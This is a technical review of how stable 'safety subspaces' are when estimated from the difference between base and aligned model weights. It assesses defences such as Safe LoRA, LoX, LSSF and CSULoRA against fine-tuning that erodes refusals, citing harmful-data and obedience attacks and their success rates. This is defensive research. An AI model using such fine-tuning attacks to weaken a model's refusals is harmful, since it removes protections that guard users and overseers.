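# How stable are safety-relevant weight subspaces estimated from a single checkpoint difference?

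## Checkpoint differences, subspaces and what "stable" means

A safety-relevant weight subspace is a small set of directions in a language model's parameters that researchers believe hold its trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Several methods estimate it by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and keeping the strongest directions of the difference. They then protect, remove or monitor those directions. Usually only one difference is available, because a developer trains and releases one aligned model. A second training run might give the same directions or quite different ones, and how much that matters depends on what the user wants from them.

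### From weights to a difference

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. An m × n weight matrix W turns an input vector x of length n into an output vector Wx of length m. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base checkpoint, and alignment fine-tuning starts from it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and uses the comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

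Fine-tuning can change every weight freely, or it can be restricted to a low-rank change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes W and trains only an added term BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is far smaller than m or n. A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is zero when training begins.

The checkpoint difference is ΔW = W_after − W_before, computed separately for each weight matrix. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses both common choices of checkpoints. The first difference is the aligned model minus the base model, which captures everything the model learned in post-training, including tone and format. The second is the base model fine-tuned only on answers labelled safe, minus the original base model, and is intended to capture only refusal and harmlessness.

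### Directions, projectors and angles

The singular value decomposition of ΔW is a sum of rank-one matrices, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are non-negative numbers, the left singular vectors uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the right singular vectors vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. For an input x, ΔW adds Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ to the output, so the component of x along vᵢ is scaled by σᵢ and comes out along uᵢ. The top-k left subspace is the span of u₁ to u_k, and the top-k right subspace is the span of v₁ to v_k. It is worth checking which side a method uses, because Ponkshe and colleagues refer to right singular vectors in their text but use the left ones in their formula.

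The k chosen vectors form the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. In *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021) point out that one should compare projectors rather than the columns of U, because rotating the columns within their span changes U but not UUᵀ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a practical example from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. The unstable features rarely reappear under another random seed, but the low-dimensional subspaces they span do.

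For two k-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal bases U₁ and U₂, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles. The sine of the largest principal angle equals the spectral norm of P₁ − P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the orthogonal projectors onto the subspaces, so it is the largest possible distance between the two projections of a unit vector. The overlap, ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F / k, is the mean of the squared cosines. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

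For example, one plane in three dimensions has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Tilting it by 60° about the first axis gives a second plane with the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, √3/2). U₁ᵀU₂ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ½, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share a line and are tilted 60° apart around it. Their overlap is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625. The projector P₁ is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 0, and P₂ has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, ¼, √3/4) and (0, √3/4, ¾). Their difference has the singular values √3/2, √3/2 and 0, and √3/2 is the sine of 60°.

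The tilted planes' overlap of 0.625 is slightly below the chance level. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space overlap by k/m on average, which here is 2/3. In real models the chance level is much lower, but it varies a great deal from matrix to matrix. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares top-16 left subspaces in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The chance level is 16/128 = 0.125 for its key and value matrices, which have 128 outputs, and about 0.003 for its gate and up matrices, which have 4,864. The average over all matrices is the 0.04 that Altaf reports for random subspaces.

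The overlap is an average, so it also hides how the agreement is spread across directions. Two planes in four dimensions overlap by 0.5 if they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, but also if both principal angles are 45°, in which case they share no direction. As Altaf notes, the overlap also leaves out the sign of each direction, its strength, and how left and right directions pair up. For example, ΔW and −ΔW overlap perfectly, although one undoes the other. The cosine between two differences, flattened into vectors, depends on all three properties and can disagree sharply with the overlap.

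### Signal and noise

Chen and colleagues build their theory on the equation M = M* + E, in which an analyst observes M, wants the singular vectors of M*, and has to live with the error E. For a checkpoint difference the same equation is

ΔW = S + E,

where the signal S is the part that would recur if the developer repeated the training, and the noise E is the part that would not. One way to make this exact is to imagine the recipe run over and over, and to take S as the average of all the resulting differences. E is then whatever one particular run adds to that average.

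These names can suggest more than they mean. S contains everything the model reliably learns from the recipe, including refusals and habits such as answering in bullet points. Whether any of S is specific to safety is a separate question. E is also part of the released weights, and the model computes with it.

E also doesn't have to look random. *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (2025) analyzes matrices of the form A_k = U*V_kᵀ + U_kW_kᵀ + E_k, where U* is a column space common to all the matrices, U_kW_kᵀ is a structured low-rank part specific to matrix k, and E_k is Gaussian noise. If training reruns follow this pattern, the middle term is a strong, clean direction that appears in only one run. It counts as noise in the sense used here, but it will pass a test for whether a direction stands out from a random matrix.

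The index on V_k also matters, because the shared output directions may be paired with different inputs in each run. The differences could then average out to almost nothing even if their top left singular subspace recurred every time. Requiring the subspace to recur is therefore weaker than requiring the matrix to recur.

### Why one difference cannot fix the split

The observed difference ΔW can be split into a signal S and a remainder E = ΔW − S in infinitely many ways, because S can be any matrix of the right shape. The signal subspace can be completely different from one split to another. For example, ΔW could be the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2. If S is the entry 3 and E the entry 2, the strongest direction of ΔW is the signal. If S is the entry 2 and E the entry 3, the signal is at 90° to the direction that a top-1 method would keep. No calculation on ΔW alone can distinguish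 the two cases.

In *Triple Component Matrix Factorization*, Shi, Fattahi and Al Kontar (2024) face the same obstacle even with several matrices, because infinitely many combinations of shared, unique and noisy parts can produce the same observations. They prove that the parts can be recovered, but only if the noise affects a small fraction of the entries, the factors are not concentrated on a few coordinates, and the unique parts do not line up with one another.

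Estimating the subspace on one part of the difference and testing it on another would require splitting a single observation into independent parts. *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single multivariate Gaussian observation cannot be split into informative independent parts without knowing its covariance. For example, let X be the observation, with noise covariance Σ, and draw fresh noise Z with covariance Σ′. Both (X + Z)/√2 and (X − Z)/√2 contain the signal, but the covariance between them is (Σ − Σ′)/2, so they are independent only if Σ′ = Σ, which requires knowing Σ. Training noise need not be Gaussian, so the theorem applies here only by analogy, though it is hard to see why a less convenient distribution would make splitting easier.

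The difference alone can't determine the split, and the easiest thing to add is an assumption about E. *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2017) assumes that every singular value of the noise is smaller than the smallest singular value of the signal. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) assumes that shuffling the entries within the columns of the noise matrix leaves its distribution unchanged. For a weight matrix, that would mean the same kind of noise in every output coordinate.

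Assumptions like these can fail badly for trained weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares LoRA updates from 15 seeds in models that predict brain activity. The updates are large, with a top singular value 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix, but the cosine between the updates of two seeds is only 0.026. An analyst who had just one of these updates and treated it as signal because it was large would be wrong about nearly all of it, if signal means weights that recur across seeds.

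Another option, which takes more compute, is to repeat the training run. The two runs give ΔW₁ = S + E₁ and ΔW₂ = S + E₂, where S is the part that recurs and E₁ and E₂ are noise. Subtracting one from the other cancels S and leaves E₁ − E₂, which measures the size of the noise. If E₁ and E₂ are independent and average to zero, the expected inner product of ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ is ‖S‖²_F, so their cosine roughly estimates the share of the update's squared norm that recurs. For the brain-encoding adapters, that share is under 3%.

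Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024) prove a general version in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*. Two measurements of the same quantity with independent errors determine the distributions of signal and noise, up to a constant shift, provided the signal's tails are not too heavy. The shift is a problem for safety work because a flaw that every run shares is indistinguishable from signal. The theorem also concerns the distribution over many such pairs, and Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues use 500 pairs in simulations they describe as small. One rerun supplies only one pair, which is enough to estimate a noise scale and get a first look at which directions recur, but not nearly enough to separate signal from noise exactly.

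### Four things a repeat can change

S is whatever recurs when training is repeated, so its content depends on what the repeat leaves alone.

**Numerical error** is the variation that remains when data, seed and settings stay the same and only the floating-point arithmetic can differ. It can still change results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts. Repeating full fine-tuning with the same seed reproduced the original log-probabilities exactly on all 1,709 test rows, but repeating LoRA with the same seed changed the predicted label on 132 rows.

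In full fine-tuning, the starting weights are given, so a new seed mostly changes the order of the examples. In LoRA, it also changes the initial A matrix. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) trained LoRA modules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The A matrices were highly similar even across different tasks when they shared an initialisation, but had little in common even on the same task when their initialisations differed. The B matrices agreed better across seeds. Since the right singular vectors of BA lie in the row space of A, the input side of a LoRA difference largely reflects its seed, and comparing two LoRA runs that share an initialisation will make the estimated subspace look more stable than it is.

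Different weight updates can produce similar behaviour. The brain-encoding adapters with almost perpendicular updates changed the predictions in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93. But behaviour can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ordinary instruction data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

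Whether such variation exceeds the effect of training depends on the training stage. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared changes in a model's internal activity with the variation among 20 seeded reruns. On its measure, SFT reruns differed from one another by 0.030 to 0.039, while the change from base model to SFT model was 0.057 to 0.064. For a DPO stage of only 29 steps, the change exceeded the corresponding variation among reruns in just one of four comparisons.

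**A new data sample.** The developer draws fresh examples from the same source. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeats one fine-tune five times on documents resampled from a single pool, and states that this bounds the variation due to resampling but does not measure variation from optimizer seeds or other recipes. Studies often change the seed and the sample together. Altaf's "second seed" also uses a new sample, so the agreement between the two runs cannot be attributed to either factor. The samples also overlap, with the two SFT runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B sharing 19% of their training rows.

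**A new method or dataset** keeps the same goal but changes how the model is trained to reach it, for example by using DPO instead of SFT or a different collection of safe answers. S then shrinks to what the different ways of making this model safe have in common.

The stability a user needs depends on what they claim about the projector. Someone who computes it from a checkpoint and applies it to that same checkpoint can argue that only numerical error matters, because they have ΔW in full and its top-k subspace is a fact about this model, whatever another run might have produced. This is a fair argument, and the best one for working from a single difference, but it does not justify calling the subspace a "safety" subspace. Singular values rank directions by the size of the change, and the usual reason to expect safety among the largest is that alignment training puts it there. That is a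 claim about the training recipe, so it has to hold for a new seed and a new data sample, unless the user directly tests how the directions affect the model's behaviour.

Other uses also require the subspace to be stable across changes in training data and method. A user may reuse the subspace on the next version of the model, or fine-tune on a public safety dataset and treat the result as a stand-in for the developer's unpublished alignment training. In either case, both the data and the method may differ from those used to train the model the user wants to protect.

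## How safety methods build a subspace from one difference

Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task can weaken its refusals, even if the new data is harmless. Most methods that build a safety subspace try to prevent or repair this damage. They use directions from ΔW either to strengthen the aligned model or to correct the update D that later fine-tuning adds to the same weights. Researchers usually judge the outcome by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

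### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed the method that several later ones build on. By default it needs the official base and chat versions of a model, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. It corrects a finished LoRA update one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get ΔW.
2. Compute C = ΔWΔWᵀ/‖ΔW‖_F.
3. Multiply the LoRA update D by C, and measure the cosine between D and CD.
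4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace D with CD. Otherwise leave D alone.

A user can also skip the threshold and replace D in the K matrices whose cosines are lowest. Either way, the user chooses layers, not a rank.

In one test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, with adapters on the query and value matrices. A threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapters. Correcting these cut the ASR from 45% to 9%, while the summary score, which was 34% before fine-tuning, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correcting about 35% of the adapters cut the ASR from 21% to 10%.

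### Why the exact projector selects nothing

Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast approximation to an exact projector,

Ĉ = ΔW(ΔWᵀΔW)⁻¹ΔWᵀ.

This is the standard projector onto the column space of ΔW. But if ΔW is square and invertible, its column space is the whole output space, and the formula reduces to Ĉ = ΔWΔW⁻¹(ΔWᵀ)⁻¹ΔWᵀ = I. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns, and full fine-tuning normally changes a matrix at least slightly in every direction. The exact projector should therefore leave every adapter unchanged. The cosine between D and ĈD would be 1, so no threshold below 1 would select a layer.

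The projector can also be the identity when the matrix is not square. The value matrices of Llama-3-8B, for example, have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so ΔWᵀΔW has no inverse. With the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, the projector is the identity if ΔW has full rank. If a matrix has more outputs than inputs, the projector is not the identity, but it keeps every output direction that ΔW reaches, however weakly.

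The published results don't fit this algebra. Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. They report that Ĉ lowered the score to 1.18. An identity matrix would have left it at 4.66, so the matrix they computed was not the identity. One possible cause is rounding error, because forming ΔWᵀΔW squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values and makes the inverse unreliable. Another is that ΔW lacked full rank.

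The later paper *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, adding a penalty on (I − Ĉ)D to the training loss to keep fine-tuning close to the alignment direction. If ΔW is square and invertible, the penalty is always zero and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, yet the paper reports an average harmful score of 4.1%, against 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The formula does make sense if ΔW is flattened into one long column, because it is then a projector onto a line and replaces D with the nearest multiple of ΔW. This reading fits Hsu and colleagues' rationale, which treats the difference as a vector in the space of all weight matrices, better than it fits their layer-by-layer matrix product.

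The approximation C, by contrast, does something definite. In terms of the singular vectors of ΔW,

C = Σ (σᵢ²/‖ΔW‖_F) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

C scales the part of D along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖ΔW‖_F. A direction with a tenth of the top singular value gets a hundredth of the top direction's weight, so C strongly favours the top directions without dropping any. Applying C twice gives a different result from applying it once, so it isn't a projector. C was supposed to approximate Ĉ, but Ĉ gives the same weight to every direction it keeps, so the two aren't close. In the PureBad test C did better, with a harmfulness score of 1.055 against 1.18 for Ĉ.

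C also shrinks D, often severely. The weights C gives to different directions add up to ‖ΔW‖_F, so they depend on how far alignment training moved the model's parameters. For example, if the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix move by 0.001 (root mean square), ‖ΔW‖_F is about 4.1. A direction with 10% of the squared norm then gets a weight of 0.41, but the average weight is 0.001. For most updates, multiplying by C would therefore be close to deleting the adapter.

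On PureBad, where Hsu and colleagues applied C to every adapter, the effect looks very much like deleting the adapters. The corrected model scored almost the same as the chat model before any fine-tuning, with 1.055 against 1.058 for harmfulness, 3.03% ASR for both, and 6.34 against 6.31 on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversation quality. Deleting the adapters would have restored the original scores exactly. The dialogue test is better evidence, because the model kept its new skill, but 57 of its 64 adapters were untouched. The main comparisons do not include the obvious control, which is to delete the other seven. Until someone runs it, Safe LoRA's safety scores are weak evidence about whether C points in the right directions.

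### LoX

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do use a hard cutoff. LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens a model before release so that later fine-tuning does less damage. It takes the top k left singular vectors of ΔW as the columns of U_k and sets

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + αU_kU_kᵀΔW.

Since U_k comes from ΔW, the last term is α times the first k terms of ΔW's singular value decomposition. With the usual setting of α = 1.25, LoX multiplies the top k singular values by 2.25 and leaves the rest unchanged.

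To choose k, Perin and colleagues rebuilt the model from the base weights plus only the top k directions in every matrix. They looked for the smallest k that kept the attack success rate (ASR) less than one percentage point above the aligned model's. They measured ASR on 100 harmful prompts, so the rule allows no more successful attacks than the aligned model had. It gave k = 6 for their main model and k = 3 for the others. They did not test k = 5 or k = 7, and they warn that the result is "not deterministic" because another language model grades the answers.

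Perin and colleagues made their own aligned checkpoints by running DPO on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. For the Llama model trained on 65,600 examples, LoX cut the ASR from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on PureBad, and from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset. But when they aligned Llama on only 22,500 examples and then fine-tuned it on ten examples that teach absolute obedience, LoX raised the average ASR from 69% to 81%.

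The best rank also depends on the attack. For fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, k = 6 gave the lowest ASR. For the obedience attack on the main model with α = 1, the ASR was 7% at k = 100 and 47% at k = 6. Six directions are enough to reproduce refusals, but others evidently help to protect them.

### LSSF

Low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF) takes its weight difference and its subspace from separate sources. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damage an aligned model's safety by fine-tuning it for three epochs on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then subtract the damaged weights from the aligned ones to get ΔW, which they call the safety vector, without needing a base model.

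To find the subspace, the method runs 128 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, it collects the inputs X, computes the outputs WX, standardises each column, and takes the left singular vectors of the result. These vectors are the main directions in which the layer's output varies on such prompts. They need not be among the top directions of the weight difference ΔW.

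The method uses the entropy of the singular values to choose the number of directions, r. Let pᵢ be the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values. Each direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, and the method keeps the fewest leading directions that together contribute more than a share η of the total. This rule gives weak directions more weight than a rule based on energy, pᵢ, would. With two directions at p = 0.9 and 0.1, the first has 90% of the energy but only 29% of the entropy, so even η = 0.5 keeps both.

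LSSF then weights the kept vectors, from α₁ for the strongest down to 1 for the weakest. Because each vector appears twice in the product U′U′ᵀ, its effective weight is the square of the assigned weight. With α₁ = 1.5, which Zhou and colleagues use in some tests, the strongest direction counts 2.25 times as much as the weakest. LSSF then multiplies the safety vector by this weighted matrix and adds the result to the fine-tuned model.

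In one test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify news left it refusing only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. LSSF raised the refusal rate to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector without projecting it onto a subspace, reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy. The projection therefore seems to help, although comparing it with projection onto a random subspace of the same rank would be a stricter test.

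### CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects a finished adapter, like Safe LoRA, but uses true projectors for both the output and input spaces. It subtracts a base checkpoint from its aligned version and keeps enough singular directions of the difference to account for 95% of its squared norm. The left singular vectors give the output projector P_L, and the right singular vectors give the input projector P_R.

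The two projectors split D into four blocks:

- P_L D P_R, inside both subspaces
- P_L D(I − P_R), inside the output subspace only
- (I − P_L)D P_R, inside the input subspace only
- (I − P_L)D(I − P_R), outside both.

CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ). If E is the squared norm of a block, E₁ that of the first block and E_total that of D, then

λ = E/(E₁ + 0.05E_total).

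This follows from minimising the change to D plus a penalty on the last three blocks. If each block has a quarter of the squared norm, λ is 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, and the last three blocks shrink to 55% of their size. If all of D is outside both subspaces, λ is 20 and D shrinks to about 5% of its size. The corrected update can have up to twice the rank of the original adapter, so a final singular value decomposition cuts the rank back.

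Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on adapters trained with 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Correction reduced the attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 48.9% to 1.3% on Gemma-3-4B. The corrected Llama scored 79.2% on instruction following, compared with 73.6% before fine-tuning and 83.0% with the uncorrected adapter. Deletion alone can't explain this result, since the model kept more than half of its gain from fine-tuning. Scaling D down uniformly might still do about as well, but the comparison didn't include that.

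They also ran Safe LoRA with τ = 0.5, which lowered the ASR on Gemma to 4.0% but left Llama at 62.1%, slightly worse than no correction. With τ = 0.35, the value that worked for Llama-2, it changed very few matrices and made almost no difference. A threshold tuned on one model evidently isn't reliable for another.

### The choices every user faces

| Method | Difference | Side | How much it keeps | What it does |
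|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | official chat model minus base | left | all directions, in selected layers | weights D by σ² |
| LoX | own DPO model minus base | left | fewest directions that preserve refusals | amplifies the top k of ΔW |
| LSSF | aligned model minus harmfully tuned copy | left, from activations | share of entropy | adds a weighted projection of ΔW |
| CSULoRA | official aligned model minus base | both | 95% of squared norm | keeps D inside, shrinks it outside |

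Subtracting an official pair of checkpoints requires no new training, but only the developer can repeat the training that produced them. A targeted difference is narrower and takes much less training to repeat. The one in LSSF takes 500 examples.

The two kinds of difference are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting changes with the difference between the aligned and base models. The average cosine was 0.0006. Independent random changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so the measured value is close to what unrelated changes would give. Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of special structure because their random directions gave 0.0085. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless got nearly the same harmfulness scores whether they used the base model or a harmfully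 tuned one as the unaligned model. This could be because Safe LoRA works mainly by shrinking the adapter. The two differences could also share a subspace despite being nearly perpendicular, but neither group measured the overlap.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a subspace without using a checkpoint difference. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, they multiply a weight matrix W by XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs on harmful prompts, and decompose the product. They freeze the leading components and start fine-tuning from the weakest ones. The resulting subspace can vary with the prompts and the checkpoint, but no second checkpoint adds noise.

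A left projector limits which output directions an update can change, and a right projector limits which input directions the update acts on. The choice makes no difference to LoX, because projecting ΔW onto its own top k left or right singular vectors gives the same matrix. The choice does matter when the projector is applied to another matrix, such as a new adapter. If the difference came from a LoRA run, CSULoRA's right projector, P_R, would largely reflect that run's random seed.

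Methods differ greatly in how many directions they keep. Perin and colleagues report how much of the norm of ΔW is in its top k directions, averaged over all matrices. Squaring their figures for the main Llama model gives roughly 15% of the squared norm for k = 10, 37% for k = 100, 65% for k = 500 and 93% for k = 2,000. The six directions LoX uses therefore contain less than 15%, while CSULoRA's 95% rule would keep more than 2,000 directions of the same update.

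These choices also affect how stable the subspace looks. Two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space already overlap by 0.49, so a high overlap at that rank would be weak evidence of stability. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of the same space overlap by only about 0.0015. Safe LoRA's exact projector is the identity for every invertible ΔW, so it would have an overlap of 1 with any rerun.

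A hard projector gives direction k full weight and direction k + 1 none. If their singular values are close, a little noise can swap them, which is why the worst-case bounds depend on the gap between those values. Weighting by σ², as C does, avoids this because swapping two directions of nearly equal weight hardly changes the matrix. However, a single strong direction can then dominate, even if it would not recur in another run. LSSF combines a cutoff with weights, but every direction it keeps has a weight of at least 1, so there is still a jump at the cutoff.

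### Nobody compared a second run

None of the four groups re-estimated its subspace from a second training run and measured how well the two estimates agreed. This omission matters because Altaf's comparisons show that the top directions of two runs of the same recipe can agree only partly.

Hsu and colleagues and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used official checkpoints, which they could not have retrained. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also trained their adapters with a single seed, and they call the subspace "only a proxy" that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with things unrelated to safety. Zhou and colleagues could have repeated their harmful fine-tuning with little compute, but they varied the number of calibration prompts instead. Refusal rates stayed at 99% or above with 32 to 512 prompts. This suggests that the number of prompts matters little in that range, but it doesn't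 show how much the safety vector would change if they fine-tuned on another 500 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explicitly claim that the safety subspace remains "largely unchanged during fine-tuning" and is separate from the model's general abilities. Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Full fine-tuning raised the model's AdvBench refusal rate from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 68% to 20%. When they projected the weight change onto the LSSF subspace and added only that part to the original model, the refusal rate was again 98% and the BBH score was 69%.

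This is good evidence that the projected part of the update produces the safety gain without most of the damage. But the paper reports no angle or overlap between the subspaces before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the subspace stayed stable. Its theoretical argument relies on the Eckart–Young theorem, by which the top singular directions give the best low-rank approximation of a matrix. The paper concludes that this approximation keeps the safety-related change and drops the part that harms general ability. However, the theorem guarantees only that the large components survive, and the paper assumes that these are the safety-related ones. A direct test of stability would run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, compute both subspaces and measure the principal angles between them, with no additional training.

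Good safety scores are a poor substitute for measuring the subspace's stability directly. Perin and colleagues ran the obedience attack three times on the same LoX model, with the same subspace, and the attack success rates were 12%, 38% and 77%. With that much variation from the attack alone, two very different subspaces could easily produce similar scores, and a single subspace could produce scores different enough to suggest two.

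Perin and colleagues also came closest to having the data needed to measure this stability. They aligned Llama-2-7B four times, on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 preference examples. The share of the squared norm in the top ten directions ranged from 15% to 22% with no clear trend, but they did not report whether the directions agreed across runs. The overlaps between these directions could be computed from the saved checkpoints, though they would not separate the effect of more data from that of a different sample.

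## Checking that the difference reflects training

A singular value decomposition of the difference between two checkpoints of the same shape will return directions with large singular values even if the models are unrelated. It is therefore worth checking that the difference reflects training before computing any subspace. The checks need only the two sets of weights and the developer's documentation.

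### Ancestry

OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Subtracting the released 1-billion-parameter base model from the released SFT model would normally show what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed. Altaf first computed the cosine between the two models' weights. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so a model and its parent should have a cosine close to 1, but Altaf got 0.00 over all 112 attention and feed-forward matrices.

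The released base model is evidently not the SFT model's parent. After the main pretraining run, Ai2 ran a shorter mid-training stage three times with different seeds. The final checkpoint of the third run, published on a separate branch, has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. According to Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the default download is the final checkpoint and uses only the third mid-training run, so it should match that run's endpoint. But Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, also found that the default download differs from the endpoints of pretraining and all three mid-training runs. They add that Ai2's logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that isn't public. The third run's endpoint is therefore the best public candidate, but it may not be the parent.

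A "safety subspace" estimated from the wrong pair of models would have normal-looking singular values. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a low stable rank means that a few directions dominate. Altaf measured stable rank as a fraction of full rank and found 0.077 for the unrelated pair, 0.080 for the real SFT update, and 0.336 for Gaussian noise. Trained weights are far from random, and so is the difference between two trained models.

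The size of the difference would have exposed this error, but stable rank ignores scale. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about 140% of that norm, whereas the real SFT update is 9.8% of the weights' norm. But size alone isn't a reliable test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differs from its base by 156% of the base's norm because its developers trained it on far more data than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

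A high cosine isn't always enough either. The other two mid-training runs have a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, so they would pass a threshold of 0.99. If an update is perpendicular to the starting weights and has relative size s, the cosine is 1/√(1 + s²). For s = 0.098 this gives 0.995, which matches the measured value, while a cosine of 0.991 corresponds to s = 0.135. Subtracting either of these runs would nearly double the squared norm of the difference, and almost half of that squared norm would come from mid-training. It is safest to compare every candidate and take the one with the highest cosine.

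Altaf's code and maths specialists have cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models. A formal test is more informative for pairs like these. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each hidden unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, one-to-one. If the models share an initialisation, each unit tends to match the one in the same position. Otherwise the matching is a random shuffle, which gives an exact p-value. The method identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including a model fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens.

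Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its behaviour, but it makes this test fail. Subtraction fails too, because it then compares each weight with an unrelated one. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a score that reordering doesn't affect. A high score with a cosine near zero would suggest that the units need realigning before subtraction.

Their score doesn't distinguish parent from child, but this matters little for a subspace because swapping the two only reverses the sign of ΔW. Confusing a parent with a sibling is worse. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a method for identifying a family's original base model from the weights, which succeeds for 94% of language-model families. The method is useful when documentation is missing, but a training log is still better evidence.

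### Rounding

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. As *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains, the available values near a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart. Rounding to the nearest one therefore erases every change smaller than |w|/512 and some changes up to |w|/256. Near 0.02, for example, the available values are 0.000122 apart, so rounding erases any change to a stored weight smaller than about 0.00006.

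Rounding does the most damage during training. AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the training program keeps its weights only in bf16, a step at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is more than 100 times too small to change a weight of 0.02, so the weight never moves. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, and 99% of the weights never changed at that learning rate. At a rate 100 times higher, 36% to 46% still never changed. Altaf's first runs had the same fault, leaving 77% to 98% of the weights unchanged.

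Only small weights can change in such a run, so the strongest directions of ΔW may partly reflect which weights were small to begin with. Because a rerun from the same base would start with the same small weights, the artefact could recur and be mistaken for an effect of training.

The remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format, so that small steps add up until they are large enough to show in bf16, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes. Saving the model in bf16 still rounds the weights, but this erases only changes that are too small in total to show in bf16.

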